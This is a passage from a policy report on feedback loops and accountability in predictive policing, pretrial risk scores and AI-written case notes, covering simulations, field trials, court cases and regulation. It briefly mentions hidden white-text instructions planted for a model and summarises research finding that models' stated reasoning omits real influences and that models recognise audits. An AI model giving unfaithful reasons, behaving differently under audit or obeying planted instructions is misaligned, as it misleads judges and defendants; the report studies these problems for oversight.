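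This can take a very long time, though. If each area starts with 50 records, B's share reaches 60% only after about 7,000 more recorded offences, which would take nearly two centuries at one visit a day. The process is faster when the areas' crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated drug crime of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of being discarded each day. Within 1,000 days, the urn model was sending nearly all patrols to the area with more crime, although it had only 57% of the total.

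Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Let w_d be the weight of crimes that officers discover and w_r the weight of crimes that residents report, with the two adding up to 1. Let λ_A and λ_B be the crime rates. A's share of patrols, x, settles where it equals A's share of new records:

x = (w_d λ_A x + w_r λ_A) / [w_d λ_A x + w_d λ_B (1 − x) + w_r (λ_A + λ_B)]

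With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, B has 52.4% of the crime and ends up with 53.6% of patrols instead of 100%. For the two Oakland areas, the same equation gives the busier one about 60%. Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports don't remove the loop, but in their urn model reports shrink its effect to a few percentage points. In their simulation of PredPol itself, forecasts remained unstable even with many reported crimes.

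They also propose correcting for uneven patrols by discarding a larger share of the crimes police discover in areas they visit more. Suppose officers make 900 visits to area A and 100 to area B, and find a crime on one visit in ten. They will record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, although the areas are alike. If the police discard 90% of the discovered crimes from A and 10% of those from B, they keep nine from each, and the software receives equal counts. Reported crimes stay in the data. In simulations, this correction brought PredPol's average forecasts close to the true rates, though individual forecasts still varied a lot.

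To avoid wasting 82 of 100 records, the police could divide each area's discovered crimes by its share of visits, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Either method requires the police to know which crimes officers discovered and how often they patrolled each area. Neither works if officers search people more aggressively in A, because the number of visits would then understate how hard they looked. If officers never visit B, they will have no discovered crimes there to reweight.

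### The Oakland and Baltimore simulations

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already tested the idea on Oakland's police records in *To predict and serve?* (2016). Oakland police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac estimated actual drug use by applying a national health survey to a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated use was spread much more evenly than arrests. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

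That result comes from biased records and doesn't require a loop. To simulate a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and fed the extra records back into the software. The forecasts for the targeted places rose further and further above those for other places. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation can't show how strong the loop would be in a real city.

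PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crimes at all. The company explains in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a good defence of its product, but it also concedes the main point about drug records. Others objected that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. HRDAG, the human rights group where Lum worked, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the department's crime reports. But few people phone the police to report a drug deal they took part in, so many of those reports presumably began with an officer.

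*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol with the simpler maps that police would otherwise use, which neither Oakland simulation did. It tested two hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crimes have clustered. One used the past month's data and the other used at least a year's. The simulation ran for 300 days from January 2019. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, and three officers had a combined 87.5% chance. The simulation added each day's detected crimes to the next day's data.

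The researchers ran eight scenarios, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven scenarios. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five or six, depending on the measure. But its distribution of patrols across neighbourhoods became less equal over time in all eight scenarios, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer-history map. By the last day, the longer-history map was detecting the most crime in six scenarios. A city that tested PredPol for only a few weeks might therefore choose it without seeing how its results would change.

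The direction of the bias also depended on which crimes were in the data. PredPol moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used all crimes. Semsar and colleagues treated the police database as a complete list of crimes, so they measured bias against records that may already be biased. They also assumed that residents of every neighbourhood were equally likely to report a crime. The simulation is still good evidence that a city can't avoid feedback loops just by going back to ordinary hot-spot maps.

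In all these simulations, patrols discover crime but never prevent it. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reinforcing loops, which push a system further in one direction, from balancing loops, which stabilise it. If a visible patrol stops burglaries, fewer victims call the police, the forecast there falls and the patrol moves on. This balancing loop could partly offset the reinforcing one, so the simulations may exaggerate the problem for crimes that patrols deter.

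### What the field trials can show

The Los Angeles trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, for 510 usable days. Each day, the software and a crime analyst each marked 20 boxes on a map for each shift, and a random draw decided which map officers received. Officers did not know there were two kinds of map. In separate accuracy tests in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime occurred in the software's boxes as in the analysts' boxes.

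Mohler and colleagues report that crime fell by 7.4% with the software's maps at average patrol time. With the analysts' maps it fell by 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. Several of the researchers had helped develop the software. In a later paper, two of the trial's researchers acknowledge that the trial was too imprecise to show that the software prevented more crime than the analysts.

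The later paper, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), mainly compared arrests by race on the two kinds of day. Across the three divisions, the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between them. Arrests inside the marked boxes rose sharply when officers used the software's map.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst's map | Arrests in boxes, software's map | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst's map | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, software's map |
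|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The software's boxes also had two to three times as many reported crimes as the analysts' boxes, so arrests per crime stayed level or fell. This is evidence that the software did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did, but it can't show that either was fair. The number of arrests inside the boxes is also small. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the software's, a difference of 6 points with a margin of error of about 11 points.

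The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Crimes recorded on both kinds of day went into the same database, and the software used all of them for its next map. Any slow distortion would have built up across the whole trial, with no separate division for comparison. A strong loop was unlikely anyway, because the software forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham and colleagues point out that these are mostly crimes that victims report. They are less optimistic about software that uses arrests, or offences where officers have a lot of discretion.

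Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a different forecasting model in 2012. Three districts received maps of blocks where the model predicted property crime in the coming month, and three similar districts used ordinary hot-spot maps. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) evaluated the trial for RAND and found no significant difference in crime. With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The planned monthly strategy meetings never took place, and the hours officers spent on the programme fell by more than 60%.

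Shreveport's model used juvenile arrests and calls about disorder as well as past property crime. Some officers in the marked blocks looked for truants and drug offences, so their work could have produced records that raised later forecasts. The predicted hot spots changed little from month to month, which might reflect lasting differences in crime, a feedback loop or both. Researchers can't tell which by comparing crime rates. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* recommends that future studies examine how offenders' responses to patrols affect forecast accuracy.

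The Markup (2021), a news organisation, examined predictions that PredPol had produced for police departments and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. These predictions are stronger evidence about the product than a simulation, but they don't show whether the pattern comes from a feedback loop, from more reported crime in those places, or from both.

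In 2023 the same newsroom checked more than 23,000 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime reported to police. Any forecast for one small box on a map during one shift will usually be wrong, so a fair test would compare these predictions with boxes chosen by an analyst or at random. Still, officers following a map with so few hits would go to many places where no victim had called, and anything they recorded there would be something they had found themselves.

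### Why victims' reports help, and what they miss

Feedback loops should be weaker for car theft than for drug possession. Victims usually report a stolen car whether or not a patrol was nearby, if only because insurers ask for a report, while a drug offence may enter the records only if an officer stops someone.

Victims' reports have their own bias, because people who distrust the police may not call. Semsar and colleagues describe a study by Akpinar and co-authors, who simulated crime and reporting in Bogotá. Software that used only victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of how much crime occurred there. Patrols did not affect the data in that simulation, so this was not a feedback loop. It could become one if residents who see few officers decide that calling is pointless and report fewer crimes, which would lower the next forecast.

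### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013, Chicago's police department drew up a list of the 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. The model used records of who had been arrested with whom. Lum and Isaac describe Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record who was on an early version of the list. A police commander visited him at home to warn him against committing further crimes.

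*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Being listed did not change a person's chance of being shot or killed, but listed people were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects.

If so, the list could have produced evidence of its own accuracy. Suppose 20 people on the list each commit one shooting, as do 20 people in an equally large comparison group. Police normally make an arrest for a quarter of shootings, which gives five arrests in each group. If detectives check the list first and solve half the shootings by people on it, they make ten arrests in that group and still five in the other. In an evaluation based on arrests, listed people would look twice as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues also measured victimisation,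 which is less prone to this distortion because police record a gunshot victim whether or not the person is on a list.

Chicago's programme grew well beyond the pilot. The city's inspector general reported in January 2020 that the programme's risk scores were unreliable, that officers had not been properly trained to use them and that access to them was poorly controlled. The office also warned that the programme may have penalised people for arrests that never led to a conviction. The police department had stopped using the programme in November 2019.

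### What agencies have measured about machine-written notes

A language model can be part of a feedback loop even if nobody retrains it. The version the county tested would stay the same, but the files it reads would keep changing, and other models would have written parts of them.

Probation officers in England and Wales already create such records with Justice Transcribe, which summarises their meetings. The published figures on its benefits come from different kinds of evidence.

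| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 75% less time spent on notes | Early results from a pilot |
| About 200,000 hours saved | An assumed 10 minutes for each of 1.2 million meetings |
| About 450,000 hours a year | A forecast based on assumptions about use and time saved |

The 75% comes from an early Ministry of Justice account of the pilot, in which staff also rated the tools 4.5 out of 5. The Ministry of Justice (2026) calls the 200,000 hours illustrative and says the calculation ignores differences in the quality of summaries. In an earlier report, the Ministry of Justice (2026) says the 450,000 hours is not observed time saved. Staff told the National Audit Office that their records had improved, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. This feedback is useful, but none of these figures measures how often summaries are wrong or how much officers change them.

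Accuracy is easier to define for a transcript than for a summary. A checker can compare each word of a transcript with the recording, but a summary has to leave things out, and two careful officers may disagree about what matters. The Ministry of Justice plans to study whether Justice Transcribe can meet the standard for Crown Court transcripts.

Evidence on police statements has a similar gap. Calder and colleagues describe an evaluation of the Hertfordshire tool that compared human-written statements with model-written ones. The two sets came from different interviews, so differences in quality could reflect differences between the cases. Calder and colleagues also give 42 examples of how such tools could affect a case, but these are reasoned scenarios and not a count of errors.

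### How written records could form a loop

Agencies have started to use models to process case notes in bulk. The ministry's Laurium software extracts structured data from free text, and analysts have used it to study subjects such as prison safety and children held on remand. In Australia, Corrective Services NSW's *Tracking housing instability using community supervision case notes* describes a text-mining tool that searches officers' notes for signs of housing problems. Such tools could help agencies notice people who need support. Both tools turn the wording of notes into data, though neither example shows a feedback loop.

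A change in who writes the notes could look like a change in people's lives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people on probation have unstable housing. Officers' notes mentioned it for 50 of them, and notes written by a transcription model mention it for 80. The recorded rate rises from 5% to 8% although nobody's housing has changed. If only one office has the new tool, its caseload will look riskier than those of neighbouring offices.

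That error creates a feedback loop if the score affects how often officers write about someone. Suppose two people behave identically, but one has a low score and meets an officer monthly, while the other has a high score and meets one weekly. Each meeting has a 10% chance of producing a note about a concern.

| | Monthly meetings | Weekly meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings in a year | 12 | 52 |
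| Expected notes of concern | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Chance of at least one | 72% | 99.6% |
| Notes of concern per meeting | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A model that reads both files at the end of the year will find more than four times as many concerns in the second, and may give that person another high score. This is the same problem as with patrols, with meetings instead of visits. The last row corrects for it in the same way, by dividing what officers found by how often they looked. A points table can include that calculation, but a language model reading a thick file may not adjust for the number of meetings unless someone supplies it, and perhaps not even then.

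Errors in police statements could spread through formal records too. Calder and colleagues give the example of a model that adds content to a witness statement and makes a weak case look strong enough to charge. If police arrest the same person again before that case ends, the pending charge adds three points to the person's new-arrest total on the PSA. The points would be correct under the scoring rules, even though the charge was based on a sentence the model invented.

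These text loops are plausible given how the systems work, but their size is unknown. They could be small if officers check drafts carefully and models make little use of repeated notes.

### People who write for the model

People may also change what they say or file once they know a model reads it. A defence lawyer might learn that letters about stable housing lower the risk score and start submitting one for every client. An officer who wants someone detained might learn which descriptions raise the score. Someone could even hide an instruction to the model in a document, using white text that a judge would not notice.

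Suppose 400 of 1,000 released defendants have a stable address and submit letters saying so, and 15% of them are rearrested, compared with 25% of the other 600. If half of the 600 then submit letters that overstate how settled they are, 700 people appear to have a stable address, and police rearrest 135 of them, or 19%. The gap between people with and without a letter shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 6, so a letter becomes less informative. Defendants with honest letters look riskier than they are, and those whose lawyers never learned about the letters get no benefit.

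If a defendant finds a real place to live because the score rewards it, his risk may actually fall. The county can distinguish this from gaming by verifying addresses and checking whether rearrest rates for people with letters change over time.

Recording could also make people say less. Someone on probation might tell an officer about a relapse but keep quiet when a machine is transcribing the meeting. The notes would then look more reassuring even though the officer knew less. A county could test this by introducing transcription in randomly chosen offices first and comparing how often people disclose problems there and in the other offices. It could measure disclosure from officers' own notes on a sample of meetings in both groups.

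### Checks for the county

The county should record what led to each new entry in its data. For an arrest, staff would note whether it began with a call from a victim or witness, an officer's own observation, or a check that the court ordered because of a score. They should also record how many meetings, tests and visits each person had. Without this information, analysts can't tell how much of a person's record is due to his behaviour and how much is due to how closely he was watched.

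Random assignment is a more direct test. The county could randomly assign close supervision to some of the defendants for whom either level of supervision would be acceptable. Here are invented results for 400 people with similar scores.

| | Ordinary supervision | Close supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 200 | 200 |
| Arrests that began with a victim or witness | 22 | 21 |
| Arrests that began with a supervision check | 6 | 19 |
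| All arrests | 28 | 40 |

The two groups should have behaved alike before supervision began. Victims and witnesses reported them at almost the same rate, so most of the 12 extra arrests probably came from closer checking. If the county used all 40 arrests to recalibrate the model, the model would overstate the risk of similar people under ordinary supervision.

Police can do the same by sending a small share of patrols to randomly chosen places. If officers usually find a crime on 10% of visits, 300 random visits to an area would be enough to estimate its rate to within about 3 percentage points. These visits provide the only data on discovered crime from places the software would never choose, though some will seem wasted. Officers should do the same things on random patrols as on predicted ones, or differences in tactics will affect the comparison.

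For written records, the county should mark every passage that a model drafted and keep the draft alongside the officer's final version. Comparing the two shows how much officers edit, but not whether they catch the mistakes, because a busy officer may approve a wrong sentence unchanged. To measure accuracy, reviewers could check the final notes against the recordings for a random sample of 200 recorded meetings. For some of those meetings, an officer should also write notes without seeing the model's draft, so that reviewers can compare notes written with and without the model from the same meeting, a comparison the Hertfordshire evaluation lacked.

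The marks on machine-written text should stay with it when someone copies it into another document. Otherwise a sentence from one model's summary could appear in a probation report, a bail file and a later summary, and look like three separate observations. With the marks in place, staff could run the risk model on a sample of files with and without the machine-written passages. If the scores differ much, reviewers should check the recordings to see which version is closer to what people said.

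## Giving the person assessed a way to challenge the result

A defendant may know something about his file that nobody else in the courtroom knows, for example that one of the convictions is his brother's. He can use that knowledge only if he learns what data the tool used. The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024) argues that a detained person and the defence lawyer need to know which data an AI system used, where the data came from and how the system produced its recommendation from it. To contest a score properly, the defendant also needs to know how often the tool is wrong about people like him and to have access to someone with the power to change the result.

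In California's prisons, the last of these can be missing. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes the California Static Risk Assessment, which scores people from 1 to 5 using facts such as age, sex and criminal record. A score of 5 excludes a prisoner from the state's community reentry programmes and puts him under "High Control" supervision on parole. The prison department cannot change a score calculated by its software, and a prisoner who disputes one has to appeal to the county that reported his criminal history. If staff calculated the score by hand, he can use the department's ordinary appeal process instead. A county can correct a wrongly recorded conviction, but it presumably can't fix a fault in the state's software, so a prisoner whose score is wrong because of a coding error like OxRec's might have no way to get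 it corrected.

### Loomis and the secret formula

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had been the driver in a shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk, the judge cited that rating at sentencing, and Loomis received six years in prison. He argued that he could not challenge the score's scientific validity because the company that developed COMPAS kept its formula secret.

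In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. He had seen his COMPAS report, and the court reasoned that he could check it against his own answers and public records. That would let a defendant find a wrong answer, but without the formula he can't tell whether the error affected his score or whether the software calculated the score correctly.

The court did set conditions. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups, not individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about race. It also had to disclose that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by the COMPAS vendor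 equivant, presents the ruling as an endorsement. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes the court's more guarded statement that it allowed COMPAS "by circumscribing its use".

These warnings contain no error rates, so a judge who reads them can't tell how cautious to be. The ruling also left open whether a secret formula would be acceptable if the score had decided the sentence, and how anyone would know that it had. A judge who has seen a "high risk" label can list several independent reasons for a sentence and still have been influenced by the label. An appeal court can't detect that influence in a single case, though researchers can measure it across many cases with a randomised trial like Dane County's.

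### Ewert and tools nobody had validated for Indigenous prisoners

Jeffrey Ewert, a federal prisoner in Canada, is Métis, one of the country's Indigenous peoples. He challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess his risk. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that scores from such tools can affect a prisoner's security level, parole and escorted absences. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the scores count as information, and that the service had broken this duty by relying on tools it had not shown to be accurate for Indigenous people.

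The Canadian approach makes the prison service responsible for checking a tool's accuracy, which a prisoner can't do himself because estimating an error rate takes hundreds of cases and he has only his own. The prison service had the records and had known about the concern since 2000.

Ewert won only a declaration that the service had broken the law. The court did not order the service to stop using the tools, and it did not say how accurate a tool has to be. His constitutional claims failed, partly because he had no evidence that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The service had failed to collect that kind of evidence. The direction of any error can't safely be guessed either, since PATTERN's general scale, used in American federal prisons, understated Native American men's risk relative to white men's.

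### Correcting an entry on a points table

The PSA meets most of the defendant's needs. Suppose the missed hearing in the car-theft example belongs to another man with the same name. The defence lawyer can see that entry on the report and look up its value, which is 2 points on the failure-to-appear table and 1 on the new-arrest table. Removing it lowers the failure-to-appear total from 4 to 2, which changes the reported score from 4 to 3. It also lowers the new-arrest total from 7 to 6, which changes that score from 5 to 4. The prosecutor and the judge can check the sums before the hearing ends.

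The lawyer can't get far with any other kind of objection. If the defendant missed the hearing because he was in hospital, the entry is correct and the score stays the same, though the judge can take the reason into account. If police arrest people more readily in his neighbourhood, he would need data on many other defendants to show that his score overstates his risk. The published table doesn't contain those data, so the county should also publish its calibration tables and error rates by group.

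### A plausible reason and the cause of a score

The supplier's language model would give the defendant a paragraph about himself, which looks much more helpful. Suppose the paragraph gives his risk as 40% and lists a missed hearing and the lack of a fixed address as the reasons. A sensible reader would accept these as grounds for concern, but they caused the score only if it would have been different without them.

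A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on the file, the instructions and the text already written. Reasons written after the 40% therefore can't have affected it. If the reasons come first, they can affect the number, but so can everything else in the file, including facts the reasons never mention.

Staff can test a reason the model gives by removing that fact from the file and running the model again. Because the model's answers vary, they should run each version of the file several times. The averages below are invented and represent 20 runs of each version.

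| Removed from the file | Did the paragraph mention it? | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 40% | – |
| The missed hearing | Yes | 39% | −1 point |
| The lack of a fixed address | Yes | 34% | −6 points |
| "Surly with the arresting officer" | No | 31% | −9 points |

If single runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin of error on each change is about 2.5 points. The officer's remark mattered most, the address mattered less, and the missed hearing had no detectable effect. A lawyer who relied on the paragraph would argue about the address and the missed hearing instead of the remark.

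The test is easy to get wrong. A missed hearing may also appear in a warrant and in the interview notes, so staff have to remove every mention. If either a pending charge or a recent conviction is enough for the model to treat someone as a persistent offender, removing one may change nothing, even though removing both lowers the score by 12 points. A gap in the file can also affect the result, so staff should try replacing the fact with an ordinary alternative, such as a note that the person attended every hearing. And since Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognised a transparent audit, the edited file should look like any other.

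One defendant's result doesn't show how reliable the paragraphs are in general. Before buying, the county could rescore each of its 200 test files twice, once without the first reason the model gave and once without a randomly chosen fact the model did not mention. If removing the stated reasons changes the scores no more than removing the random facts does, nobody should tell a defendant that the paragraph explains his score.

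### What researchers have found about stated reasoning

Researchers at Anthropic used a similar method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a thorough explanation can still omit what produced the answer.

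Another study planted no hints and found far fewer problems in some models. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one thing is bigger than another and whether it is smaller. They measured how often models gave contradictory answers and argued coherently for both. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did poorly on the test with planted hints. A model can reason consistently from the facts and still leave out an influence that would be awkward to mention, such as dialect in a bail file.

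Those models are out of date and neither study used case files, but work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. GPT-5's justifications did not reliably explain its parole predictions. In Zhang and Coston's tests, newer models often described a problem in prose and then wrote code that ignored it. Neither result gives an error rate for the county's model, so the county would have to run its own removal test.

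### Why written reasons are still worth having

Even an unreliable reason gives the defence something specific to answer. If the model's explanation says that the defendant "failed to attend court in March", his lawyer can produce a hospital letter showing why. If it mentions an assault conviction he doesn't have, the error is visible, which a risk estimate of 40% alone would have hidden. The judge reads the explanation too, so correcting a false statement matters even if the statement didn't affect the estimate.

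The reasons people give aren't always the real causes of their decisions either. In the trial by Anthropic's researchers, few participants mentioned the AI agent when they justified their choices, though it had usually steered them. Courts still require judges to give reasons, because an appeal court can overturn a decision if its reasons are wrong. Disproving a model's reasons has no such effect unless the county decides that it should. If the defence disproves the main reason for a score of 40% and the score doesn't change, someone has to decide whether it still counts.

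The county could settle this in advance with a procedure. Before the hearing, the defence would receive the exact file given to the model, the corrected probability, the paragraph explaining it and the error rates. If the defence documents a mistake, a clerk would correct the file and run the model on it again a fixed number of times, and the judge would see the old and new averages. If the average hardly changes after the defence has disproved the main reason in the paragraph, the judge should set the paragraph aside and treat the number as unexplained. Neither side should get a rerun without a documented correction, or lawyers could keep resubmitting a borderline file until they got a result they liked.

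A defendant may not have time to challenge his score before a bail decision, because the hearing can last only a few minutes and he may meet his lawyer just before it. The county should therefore also accept challenges after the hearing and quickly bring him back before a judge if a correction changes his score. Computing costs are unlikely to be an obstacle.

### The EU AI Act and the argument over OxRec

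Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) write in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?") that using OxRec without any human involvement would be prohibited.

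Other AI systems that assess the risk of offending for law enforcement are "high-risk" and must meet requirements on risk management, data, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but it does not require anyone to test whether the explanation gives the real causes. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of use.

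All of this applies only to tools that count as AI, and in the Netherlands it is disputed which tools do. The Dutch justice inspectorate decided that OxRec is an AI system because its developers set the weights using a regression on prisoners' records. It decided that three other probation tools, including the STATIC-99R for sexual offences, are not AI systems because people devised their scoring rules.

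Both sides agree that OxRec doesn't go on learning once it is in use, but the Act doesn't require that. They disagree about whether it can "infer" how to produce an output, which the Act does require. Bijlsma and colleagues consider two reasons to doubt it:

- **OxRec may be too simple.** The European Commission's guidelines exclude systems that do no more than a rule of thumb, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec combines several risk factors, so this exclusion probably doesn't apply.
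- **People chose its structure.** The developers decided which facts to include, and the regression only set the weights. But some spam filters work in much the same way, and computer scientists call those machine learning.

They find the inspectorate's reasoning persuasive at first sight, but think a narrower definition is also defensible. They are less convinced by its distinction between OxRec and the other three tools, because the exception for human-written rules seems meant for simple jobs such as sorting a database. A broad definition could make the Act a law on statistics in general, covering much ordinary work in schools, banks and hospitals, but a narrow one would leave people without protection from scores that can affect their freedom, in a field the Act lists as high-risk. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which definition applies.

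For the person assessed, the "AI" label is a poor guide to what needs checking. One of the five tools in Ewert's case was the Static-99, an earlier version of the STATIC-99R. The failure to validate it for Indigenous prisoners broke Canadian law, but the AI Act would not apply to it under the Dutch inspectorate's reading. Some tools also exist on paper, and a form filled in by hand isn't a "machine-based system", even if it has the same questions and points as the software version. A language model would count as AI on either reading.

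### Ontario's recommendations and the American framework

Canada has no equivalent law. The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), published in October, is the final report of a long study and makes 29 recommendations. So (2026), in *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice*, quotes its finding that no Canadian government has yet legislated on AI in policing or criminal courts. The commission wants provincial legislation with mandatory public disclosure, impact assessments, continuous auditing and fixed risk categories. The commission's *Project Overview* also proposes a public registry of AI systems and a dedicated supervisory body.

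The commission's most useful proposals for a defendant are that the province increase legal aid funding for cases with AI evidence, and that Legal Aid Ontario set up a centre to train lawyers, do research and support test cases. A defendant can do little with a right to inspect a language model's file and rerun it if their lawyer has never done so and has many other clients to represent that morning.

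The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) provides a voluntary framework for US agencies. Before buying a system, an agency answers six screening questions, including whether the system would impair someone's right to contest or appeal a decision. If it would and the agency can't fix the problem, the agency should not use the system. The supplier's model would count as "substantial risk" because it influences pretrial release, so the county would need procedures that let people challenge decisions, learn how AI was used in their case and present new information. The county would also have to keep its logs available for appeals.

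Under the framework, agencies should also require complex systems to give a plain-language explanation specific to each case. This makes sense for an opaque scoring formula, but a language model can easily comply by writing a paragraph that has little to do with the score. The county should add a removal test to the contract.

### State laws in the US

Idaho has gone furthest in rejecting secret formulas. A 2019 law lets defendants review all the calculations and data behind their own pretrial scores, and prevents developers from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. Such a law would have given Loomis a much stronger claim, though Idaho's covers pretrial tools and not sentencing. A right to see the calculations works best when the score is a sum of nine weights. A language model performs billions of operations for each answer, and no lawyer could learn anything from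 a printout of them. For a language model, the practical equivalent is a right to change details in the file and see how the score changes.

California requires its technology department to list the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use. *California admits using high-risk AI* (CalMatters, June 2026) reported that the state had found six, after reporting none a year earlier. Three belong to the prison department, and at least two, COMPAS and the static risk assessment, are long-established risk tools. Agencies decide for themselves what to report, and six agencies withdrew systems they had first listed. A prisoner can learn from the inventory that a tool exists, but not what information it used about him. California's 2025 law on police reports may help him more, because it requires officers to disclose when AI wrote all or part of a report and to keep the first draft, so a lawyer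 can compare the two versions.

### A judge who privately asks a chatbot

Nearly all these rules assume that an agency has chosen a system and knowingly uses it. But a judge with a difficult case could paste a police report into a chatbot and ask whether the defendant is dangerous. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) notes that judges across the courts and tribunals service of England and Wales now have Microsoft Copilot, with guidance on using it. CBA National Magazine's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026) reports that Canadian courts already use AI to help write judgments.

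The table gives a reading of how far each rule would reach. No court appears to have settled the question for any of them.

| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Would it reach the judge's question? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on prediction from profiling alone | Yes | Only if the chatbot's assessment rested solely on profiling or personality traits |
| EU high-risk duties | No | Unclear, because they depend on what a system is intended for, and a chatbot is for general use |
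| Ontario's recommendations | No | Perhaps, if new laws cover informal use while protecting judicial independence |
| Council on Criminal Justice framework | Voluntary | Yes, if the court adopts the policy on general-purpose tools that it recommends |
| Idaho's pretrial law | Yes | Arguably, if the judge asked for a risk estimate |
| California's inventory | Yes | No, because it lists systems that state agencies use |
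| California's court rule on generative AI | Yes | No, because it covers judges only for tasks other than deciding cases |

California's courts also have a standard on how judges should use generative AI when they decide cases, but it is advisory.

Older law may go further than any of these. The American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case on their own. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that relied partly on a confidential report the defence had not fully seen. Loomis lost a similar argument because he had access to the COMPAS report. A defendant whose judge privately consulted a chatbot and relied on its answer would have a better case than Loomis did, but he would first have to find out that the judge had done so. *Human Rights and the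 Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them.

The county should therefore forbid judges and staff from asking any unapproved AI system about a defendant's risk. If a judge asks one for other help with a case, such as summarizing a long record, the judge should put the request and the answer on the record before ruling, so both sides can respond. The county can check the logs on its own computers, but it would have to rely on judges to be honest about using their personal phones.
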